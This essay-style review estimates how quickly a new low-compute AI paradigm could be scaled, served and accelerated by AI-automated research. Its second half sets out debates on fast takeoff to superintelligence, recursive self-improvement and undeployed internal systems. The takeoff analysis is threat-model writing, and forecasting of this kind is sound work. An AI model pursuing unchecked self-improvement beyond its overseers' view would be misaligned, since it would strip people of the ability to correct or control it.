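The longest worthwhile training run would probably be shorter for a new paradigm, because early versions tend to improve quickly. If its algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months. Developers who started a longer run could expect a competitor to start later with a better version and finish first. This supports Byrnes's view that researchers would improve a new method before committing to a very long run.

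For a method that needs more compute than this allows, companies have to connect several sites or wait for bigger ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. At 25% efficiency, a site that size could complete in 27 days the 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run calculated earlier for Greenblatt's example of an inefficient early system. So even a very inefficient first version of a brain-like method might not have to wait for new construction.

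A method that needed a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 14 months on the same site, which is too long. The Goodnight site, which Google DeepMind is due to use, should have the equivalent of 2 million H100s by October 2027 and could finish the run in under eight months.

Large data centers usually take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Fitting out a finished building typically takes 150 days, which is what Epoch AI assumes when it has no better evidence. Parts of a site can open much earlier than the whole. xAI's Colossus 2 had no working chips in September 2025, but had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October and 560,000 by the following April. xAI had aimed to bring the site to a gigawatt of power in 12 months, the fastest schedule of five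 such sites due in 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than constructing it. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center?* reports that the wait for a grid connection has risen from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Manufacturers take two to four years to deliver the large transformers a site needs. Plans also change for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and that Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers.

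Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main limits in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers had enough processors. A method that did more arithmetic and used less memory might therefore be easier to supply with chips.

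Methods that need a new kind of chip take the longest to scale up. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, and that chips made from new materials take 10 to 20 years. A chip is also worth making only if the manufacturer expects it to be used for at least three years, which discourages manufacturers from designing one for an unproven method. But once the chip existed, it could spread quickly. The world's total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a new chip that took over all sales would supply about 60% of the total after a year.

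### Serving many users

A trained model needs chips every time someone uses it, so a method that needs little computation for training can still take a long time to reach many people. *How well does RL scale?* estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more computation to train than the models they started from, but could need 30 times as much to run.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce from a language model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If every chip were already busy and a new method needed 30 times as much computation per answer, capacity would take about 2.8 years (ln 30 / ln 3.4) to grow enough to serve the same number of people. In practice, a company would first offer the method to customers who would pay more, use it only for difficult questions and work on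 making it cheaper to run.

Memory often limits serving more than arithmetic does, because the chips have to read the model's parameters to produce each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Reading them 1,000 times, once for each token of a typical reply, takes a GB200 rack 868 milliseconds. But the rack can use each reading for many users at once. For questions of about 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI calculates that total output keeps rising until the rack serves about 870 users simultaneously. With questions of 25,000 tokens, that limit falls to 130 users, because attention to long texts takes up more of the rack's arithmetic capacity.

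The growth in capacity also depends on what people use models for. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The measure assumes that an agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 more with each request. On this workload, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, NVIDIA's older chip, mainly because of the GB300's memory, links to other chips and support for lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI expects only about a 2.2-fold gain from the next generation, so growth will probably slow. These figures describe potential capacity, and when Epoch AI checked the measure with Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

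A new design can raise serving capacity without new chips. Hybrids, for example, do this by using less memory per user. A GB300 has roughly 290 gigabytes of memory. If each user has 262,000 tokens of stored text, that is enough for four users of MiniMax M2.5 or about 90 users of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid, before counting the models' own parameters. The shortage of serving capacity is a reason to adopt such a method sooner.

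A method that learns continually from each user could have the opposite effect. If each user needed a separate copy of a model the size of Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory would hold 26 copies, so the rack could serve 26 people at a time instead of about 870. If the copies differed only slightly, developers could avoid most of the extra memory use by storing the common part once. A system that a small company could afford to train might still need a large company's data centers to reach the public if the copies differed throughout.

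## Can AI systems that do research shorten the delay?

AI systems that do research could shorten the deployment delay a good deal. Scaling up a promising method probably takes two to three years, and most of that time goes to work that people now do rather than to computation. But that work relies on experiments, which need compute. The possible speedup therefore depends on how well extra research labor, human or AI, can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and published estimates of this disagree completely.

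### Which parts of the delay can labor shorten?

| Part of the delay | Effect of more research labor |
|---|---|
| Finding ideas, or noticing old ones | Large, but someone still has to test them |
| Writing and debugging code | Large |
| Tuning a method as models grow | Moderate, since each setting needs trial runs |
| Making a method run well on existing chips | Large, until the chips approach full speed |
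| Waiting for training runs | Indirect, through more efficient methods |
| Waiting for chips and data centers | Small |
| Waiting for real-world data | Indirect, through methods that need less of it |

Suppose a method takes 30 months to reach a leading system, with 20 months of research labor and 10 months of waiting for experiments, the final training run and real-world data. If AI makes the labor ten times as fast, the delay falls to 12 months. Even infinitely fast labor would leave a delay of 10 months. To shorten the delay further, the AI would have to find ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

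AI helps most where a computer can check the result quickly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that reduced language model training time by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will speed up work on running models efficiently more than work on new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test. But efficiency gains are limited. If a training run uses chips at 25% of their peak speed, perfect code could make it only four times as fast. That would still matter for a method like mixture of experts, which ran inefficiently on chips for years.

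AI agents also seem to run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test based on the speed contest in which Muon first set a record. Human labor cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements for less money, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what agents can do in general.

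### Replacing compute with labor

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and adding only one of them soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort:

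F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the compute available for research, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table shows how much research effort increases if labor grows but compute doesn't, with equal weights on compute and labor.

| Increase in labor | σ = 0 | σ ≈ 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
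| 10 times | 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.7 | No limit | No limit |

The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with roughly this value and no additional compute, AI software could never progress more than six times as fast as it does today. But an estimate from manufacturing may not apply well to AI experiments.

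Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results from two measures of compute. σ was 2.58 when they used raw operations and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

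The two answers conflict because the price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies responded to cheaper operations by using far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace labor. But they kept shifting their spending toward compute even as full-size experiments became more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't do without such experiments.

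Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although the two sources may define training differently.

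The right measure of compute depends on whether small experiments can show which methods will work at full size. They often can when a refinement gives the same advantage at every scale, so the first estimate may be more accurate for such refinements. The second seems more accurate for methods whose advantage changes with scale.

Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on substitution between labor and compute inconclusive. To measure it, they suggest that companies give teams random amounts of each, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. AI systems that do research complicate the comparison further, because they use compute that could otherwise go to experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

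Cunningham and colleagues also estimate when AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that making training algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, acceleration would sustain itself only if those 6.5 points also raised research effort by a factor of 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by 16 points, which is about 9% per point and probably an overestimate.

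However, the gain per point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming. The deployment delay can also shrink even if AI research doesn't reach this threshold. Research that became permanently three times as fast would bring new methods into use sooner, even if it never accelerated again.

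### What Anthropic and METR measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

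Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly but didn't help with anything else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the rest, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

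METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to study the speed of progress there, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a benchmark index that included unreleased models. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.

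Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR warns that this could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reasoning models may also be a cause. Epoch AI found that public measures of AI progress had also sped up, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR agrees that causes other than AI labor probably played a large role in late 2025.

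Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that researchers were producing more than twice as much overall if the new code was as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

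Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging how far labor can replace compute. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not have settled the question.

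METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This is good evidence that research can speed up without a matching increase in compute growth. But compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show how much progress AI labor could make with a fixed supply. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

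If every part of scaling up a new method went twice as fast, a delay of two to three years would shrink to 12 to 18 months. METR's result doesn't establish that a new paradigm would see this speedup, because METR measured improvement in models from a company with mature tools and years of experience with transformers. Developers working on a new paradigm would at first lack comparable tools and experience.

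### Progress with compute held fixed

Past algorithmic progress would have been much slower if training compute hadn't grown. In Forethought's calculation, which uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

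Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how this could limit automated research:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, doubling A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the real relationship is anything like this, a large team of AI researchers with a fixed cluster could develop many excellent methods that it can't yet use.

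In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete slows in proportion to growth in compute. The model assumes that software alone can't drive a runaway acceleration, so it can't show whether AI systems that do research could prevent this slowdown.

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that earlier models of automated research mostly left out this dependence on training compute, and so may have exaggerated what research labor can achieve. He expects automated research to speed up progress, but puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year at only about 15%. He adds that AI researchers might get around the limit by finding methods that greatly improve results at existing budgets, or by building better training data and environments, which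 may depend less on scale.

The same evidence can also support a more optimistic forecast. If some methods become useful only above a certain amount of compute, researchers can infer little from past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP about what they might find with today's budgets. Forethought suggests that researchers with 10³² FLOP might discover many methods that nobody could have recognized at 10²⁷. A company that stopped adding chips after reaching that scale could still have many methods left to explore.

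Researchers may also have found so many methods that favor large compute budgets because they had large budgets. Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to look for methods they don't have the compute to test. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. The 13-month doubling time might then underestimate progress with fixed compute, because it comes from a period when leading developers were mostly trying to use more compute.

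### Would cheap experiments remove the bottleneck?

A paradigm that needed little compute would remove much of the bottleneck during its early development. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, research is limited by the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training run. An ordinary efficiency gain doesn't raise that number if the company uses the saved compute to train a stronger AI system. If a very small training run were enough to produce a powerful system, the company could run far more full-size experiments with the same research compute.

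If Byrnes is right in guessing that a human-level system needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, one run would cost about $45,000 at the speed and price assumed earlier. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 47 days for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could do 5,000 of these smaller runs in the same time. AI researchers could then test every promising change directly, without having to guess which results from small models would hold at full size. Even if labor and compute are strong complements, compute would do little to limit progress until labor had grown enough to use all of those experiments.

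Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, even if each one uses little compute. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP takes about 22 hours on 1,000 chips, if the method can use that many at once. At that rate, a team could complete fewer than 400 runs in a row in a year. If each run took two weeks, as in one of Byrnes's descriptions, the team could complete only 26. Running thousands of experiments in parallel helps a team compare designs, but it helps less when each discovery depends on the last. A method that learned from people or robots in real time could be even slower.

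The bottleneck could also return once the method worked. If a larger run produced a more capable system, companies would soon want to train one on an entire cluster, and full-size experiments would again need a lot of compute. Experiments that use little compute would therefore shorten the time to a first powerful system more reliably than the time to the best one.

None of this helps until someone finds the paradigm. Experiments that need little compute should make the search easier to automate, since AI agents do best when they can check results quickly. But Cunningham and colleagues suspect that agents good at improving benchmark scores might be much worse at finding an algorithm that learns efficiently in unfamiliar environments, which a brain-like paradigm would need. They add that a system focused only on benchmarks might still come across such an algorithm. If the algorithm needed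 as little compute as Byrnes expects, the system could test it at full size within days, using a small fraction of the chips its developers already had.

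## Would a low-compute paradigm arrive gradually or suddenly?

A paradigm that needed little compute would probably go from its first clear usefulness to superintelligence within months or a few years. Byrnes thinks this transition, called takeoff, could take less than a week, and that almost nobody would be using the method beforehand. This faster scenario depends on the doubtful premises that early versions would be good for almost nothing and that developers couldn't make them useful by combining them with language models.

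### Byrnes's argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex has and language models lack. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of those theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies.

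A system with this core could learn any job by itself. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt it to each new field, just as nobody has to breed a new kind of human for industrial design. Many economists expect people to do this adaptation, and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do it. If Byrnes is right, this would remove one of the slowest stages in deploying earlier methods.

Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. In his view, a brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. It would look unimpressive for a long time, but nothing in particular would stop it at human level. Developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious or let many copies share what they learn.

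Byrnes expects most of the work on a low-compute paradigm to come before anyone takes it seriously. He sets that threshold at results that language models can't match, such as real help with AI research or a large new commercial use. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

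He expects this to take between zero and two years of calendar time. A team of 15 could do thirty person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run would cross both thresholds. The resulting system could learn an unfamiliar subject faster and more deeply than any person, though it wouldn't know everything.

Byrnes puts this in terms of a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

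rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think optimization power will rise sharply once AI does the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low, so takeoff would be fast even if optimization power didn't increase.

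Only the last part of this process would be sudden. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to take another 5 to 25 years to arrive, and small demonstrations of it could exist long before then. The delay between the first demonstration and deployment could still be decades.

### How much work would remain?

Greenblatt doubts that a method with a simple core would necessarily take little work to develop. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet these models took many years to develop. He also thinks the brain is a good deal more complex than language models.

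Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that because evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm may combine about 20 separate innovations. Developers who found a few of them might get an AI that was expensive or no better than an unskilled worker, then spend years finding the rest. A third commenter replies that the order matters. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a finished engine part by part might get nothing to move until the last part was in place.

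Byrnes accepts that the algorithm could have many parts, but he thinks most of them would have to be in place before the system did anything language models couldn't. He challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would let a method do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He adds that once people understood the algorithm's outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers could help them fill in the details.

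Greenblatt's candidate is the inefficiency of early versions. While developers were reducing it, the supply of chips could limit progress.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because Byrnes's threshold rises as language models improve. To cross it, a new method has to do something language models can't. Each improvement in language models keeps the new method below the threshold for longer and leaves less work between the threshold and superintelligence. Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years for that work could therefore be about right even if the paradigm took thousands of person-years to develop in total.

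### What Go shows about the human range

Byrnes cites AlphaZero as a system that was hard to bring to the level of a skilled player but easy to take far beyond it. Greenblatt tried to measure how easy, using its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its Elo rating, which is based on game results, rose from 2,400 (about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player) to 4,000 (somewhat above the best player).

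That gain took less than three times as much compute. Greenblatt calculates that it equals about 1.9 standard deviations (SD) if there are 100,000 to 1 million Go players, or roughly 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute. He thinks progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Overall, he estimates 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase. For general AI at the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 SD.

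He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median, the best player 4.5 above and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 above. These figures imply the following increases in compute.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | From skilled to strongly superhuman | From the best human to strongly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 24 times | 6 times |
| 2 SD | 560 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 SD | 38,000 times | 320 times |

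Greenblatt's own estimate for the middle column, based on AlphaZero, is 30 to 300 times. He notes that this is small in some ways but not in others.

How long such an increase takes depends mostly on the starting point. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, a run 300 times larger would take under three days on 100,000 H800s at the efficiency assumed earlier. Even a run 38,000 times larger would take only about seven weeks on an existing site with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s. Developers would cross the human range quickly because the chips they needed would already be installed.

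If the first system to match top experts needs 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as in Greenblatt's example of an inefficient early version, the last column applies, and larger runs would have to wait for more chips. At fourfold annual growth, compute takes 1.2 to 4.2 years to increase by a factor of 6 to 320. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Both calculations assume that general intelligence improves with compute as steadily as skill at Go does, but nobody knows whether this is true.

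Computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and before AlphaZero, programs that used human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. Byrnes compares language models to those older programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that, by this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial part of human work. The new paradigm would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute, which is very different from a small group surprising the world.

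### Could developers make early versions useful?

Greenblatt thinks developers could smooth the transition by combining the new method with existing ones, for example by training it on human text. Byrnes's doubts about imitation, described earlier, apply only to copying what people say, and he accepts that learning to predict what they say is helpful. Greenblatt thinks the distinction is unimportant, because either kind of learning would make human data useful to a weaker system.

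Byrnes also replies that a combined system no better than a language model wouldn't have crossed his threshold. He doubts, too, that developers could transfer much else from the brain to language models. Developers already use several of the brain's other techniques, such as learning from rewards, and he thinks the cortex is what they lack.

Greenblatt has the better case. Developers would have strong commercial reasons to try every combination, and they wouldn't need to copy the brain faithfully if some other design worked sooner. No one knows whether any combination would work, but Byrnes's scenario could happen only if nearly all of them failed.

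### Why Byrnes expects no deployment

Byrnes's central expectation is that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has deployed the new paradigm, possibly even inside the company that developed it. He makes an exception for niche uses, such as robotics. He gives five main reasons:

- Until shortly before superintelligence, the method wouldn't be useful for any notable intellectual work.
- Its developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for huge numbers of chips.
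- Engineers could achieve more by improving the model than by turning the current version into a product, because easy improvements would be plentiful and experiments cheap.
- Developers might hold the system back over safety or ethical concerns. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have a strong claim to being conscious.
- They might want to study it for a while before offering it to the public.

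These reasons are fairly convincing for public products. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT most of a year before releasing it, so a takeoff lasting a few months could happen between training and release. The reasons are less convincing for internal use, because a research assistant doesn't need to be a polished product and AI companies already use their own models for research. Byrnes's argument that nobody would use the system internally therefore depends almost entirely on his first reason.

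The argument about revenue also seems weak, because developers have to pay for researchers as well as chips, and investors expect results. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes prominent researchers who have left leading AI companies to look for alternatives to language models. With billions involved, a promising result might not stay obscure for long. But that funding could also let a company postpone its first product.

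### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's answer

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a method for training language models on human feedback, has long argued that AI progress will be continuous. He reasons that if a much more powerful kind of AI were within reach, someone would probably have found it already, because so many people stand to profit. He also expects developers to use machines' speed, size and ability to be copied to compensate for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so these advantages wouldn't all take effect at once afterwards.

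He predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has achieved. On this view, people would see AI transforming the economy well before superintelligence.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

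Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano relies on AI improving itself. He considers human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so. He therefore expects AI to become much better than people at AI research, with each improvement helping it find the next. Byrnes agrees that this could happen but thinks it matters less. In his view, a system that good at research would already have the general ability that makes it superhuman elsewhere, so self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was nearly over.

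The AI boom is some evidence for Christiano's continuous view. Greenblatt points out that this view predicts huge investment in weaker AI systems, while Yudkowsky expected little economic effect before the decisive advance. Greenblatt treats the investment as about 2 to 1 evidence for a slower takeoff, so someone who was 90% confident in Yudkowsky's view should still be about 82% confident.

Continuous progress can also be fast. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says he expects AI to start automating AI research, leading to much faster gains within a year or two. This route doesn't require a new paradigm. It brings his dates closer to those of people who expect a sudden takeoff, but companies would already be using powerful AI widely before superintelligence arrived.

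In 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of a jump worth at least two years of AI progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at 20% before extremely powerful superintelligence. He gave about 3% to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI.

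### From a prototype to the largest clusters in a year

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, takes a position between these two in a discussion with Byrnes. He writes that no existing prototype of a better learning method is close enough to need only more compute, so superintelligence may still be far away. But someone could invent such a prototype at any time, and developers could then scale it up to the size of the leading models within a year. He cites as a precedent the spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025.

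The growth rates used earlier give a similar answer if the prototype is already fairly large. If compute for the new method grows a thousandfold a year and the leading runs grow fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, a method that starts at 4 × 10²³ FLOP catches up in one year, and one that starts at 2 × 10²² FLOP takes about 18 months. Nesov's precedent is a favorable case because developers could add that training to models they already had.

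Nesov doubts that a gaming card would have enough memory or speed. He also thinks language models will probably reach human-level AI without the missing breakthrough, as they grow from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion. Such systems would still be slow to learn deep skills, so he doesn't expect them to lead quickly to superintelligence.

| | Expected speed | What people would be using beforehand |
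|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 0 to 2 years from first clear usefulness to superintelligence | Language models, with the new method in niche uses at most |
| Nesov | About a year from a working prototype to leading scale | Language models |
| Greenblatt | Six months to a few years, possibly a decade | Weaker versions of the new method, perhaps combined with language models |
| Christiano | Continuous, but potentially very fast | Increasingly powerful AI throughout the economy |
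| Yudkowsky | Very fast once AI can improve itself | AI with little economic effect |

Byrnes's and Greenblatt's time ranges overlap a good deal. They disagree more about whether a weaker version would be in use first, and whether its developers would need a large cluster.

### What language models show about later refinements

If researchers quickly get close to the best possible version of a method, a new paradigm should mature fast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that this is roughly what happened with language models. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the correction to the balance between parameters and training data, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, or around 30% a year.

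He counts other kinds of progress separately, including better data, methods for handling long texts, new training stages and tuning software for particular chips.

Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, a language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, chip-specific tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is plausible and didn't measure them.

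In 2018, Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the best machine learning systems of 2017 in three years if they had that year's hardware, data and ordinary software. That is 60 person-years of work, twice Byrnes's upper estimate for reaching superintelligence.

If refinements add only a factor of ten, the first good version of a new paradigm would be about ten times less efficient than the mature one, not a thousand times. A method that eventually needed 2 × 10²² FLOP would start at around 2 × 10²³, which would cost about $450,000 at the prices assumed earlier. A small company could afford that, so this evidence favors Byrnes over Greenblatt on who could build the first powerful system.

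It is much weaker evidence of how soon superintelligence would follow. A tenfold gain in efficiency wasn't enough to turn GPT-2 into a modern reasoning model. Developers also used far more compute, improved the data, and added training on human feedback and checkable problems, all of which took years. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on training data in the same way, and that researchers could test changes quickly because it would need so little compute. But those are assumptions about the new paradigm that the history of language models can't confirm.

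A history of a few large steps could also be evidence for a slow takeoff. If progress depends mostly on rare big ideas, and the new paradigm needs several, developers might wait years for each one.

The tenfold figure is disputed. It agrees fairly well with the small-scale experiments described earlier, which found a 3.7-fold gain from model changes between 2019 and 2025. But critics in the comments list more than a dozen changes in recent Chinese models that the study Byrnes relied on didn't test, and others note that small experiments can miss gains that appear only in large models. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put algorithmic progress at perhaps fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate double-counts some hardware improvements. He points out that he has never trained a language model, and he calls the comparison with a future paradigm fairly weak evidence.

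### Would people or AI systems find the new paradigm?

In 2025 Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, so a valuable idea can evidently go undiscovered for a long time. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars from companies would have produced a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had developed with Claude. Two organizations that maintain proof-checking software certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

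Byrnes's original point still holds, because mathematicians did miss the proof for 167 years. The way the search ended also supports his case for sudden discoveries. But it counts against his prediction that people will find the next paradigm with language models as a research tool comparable to Google or PyTorch, a popular programming library. Alpöge's letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a much larger role for Claude. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and steered Claude toward a similar situation in the full problem, after which Claude far outpaced him.

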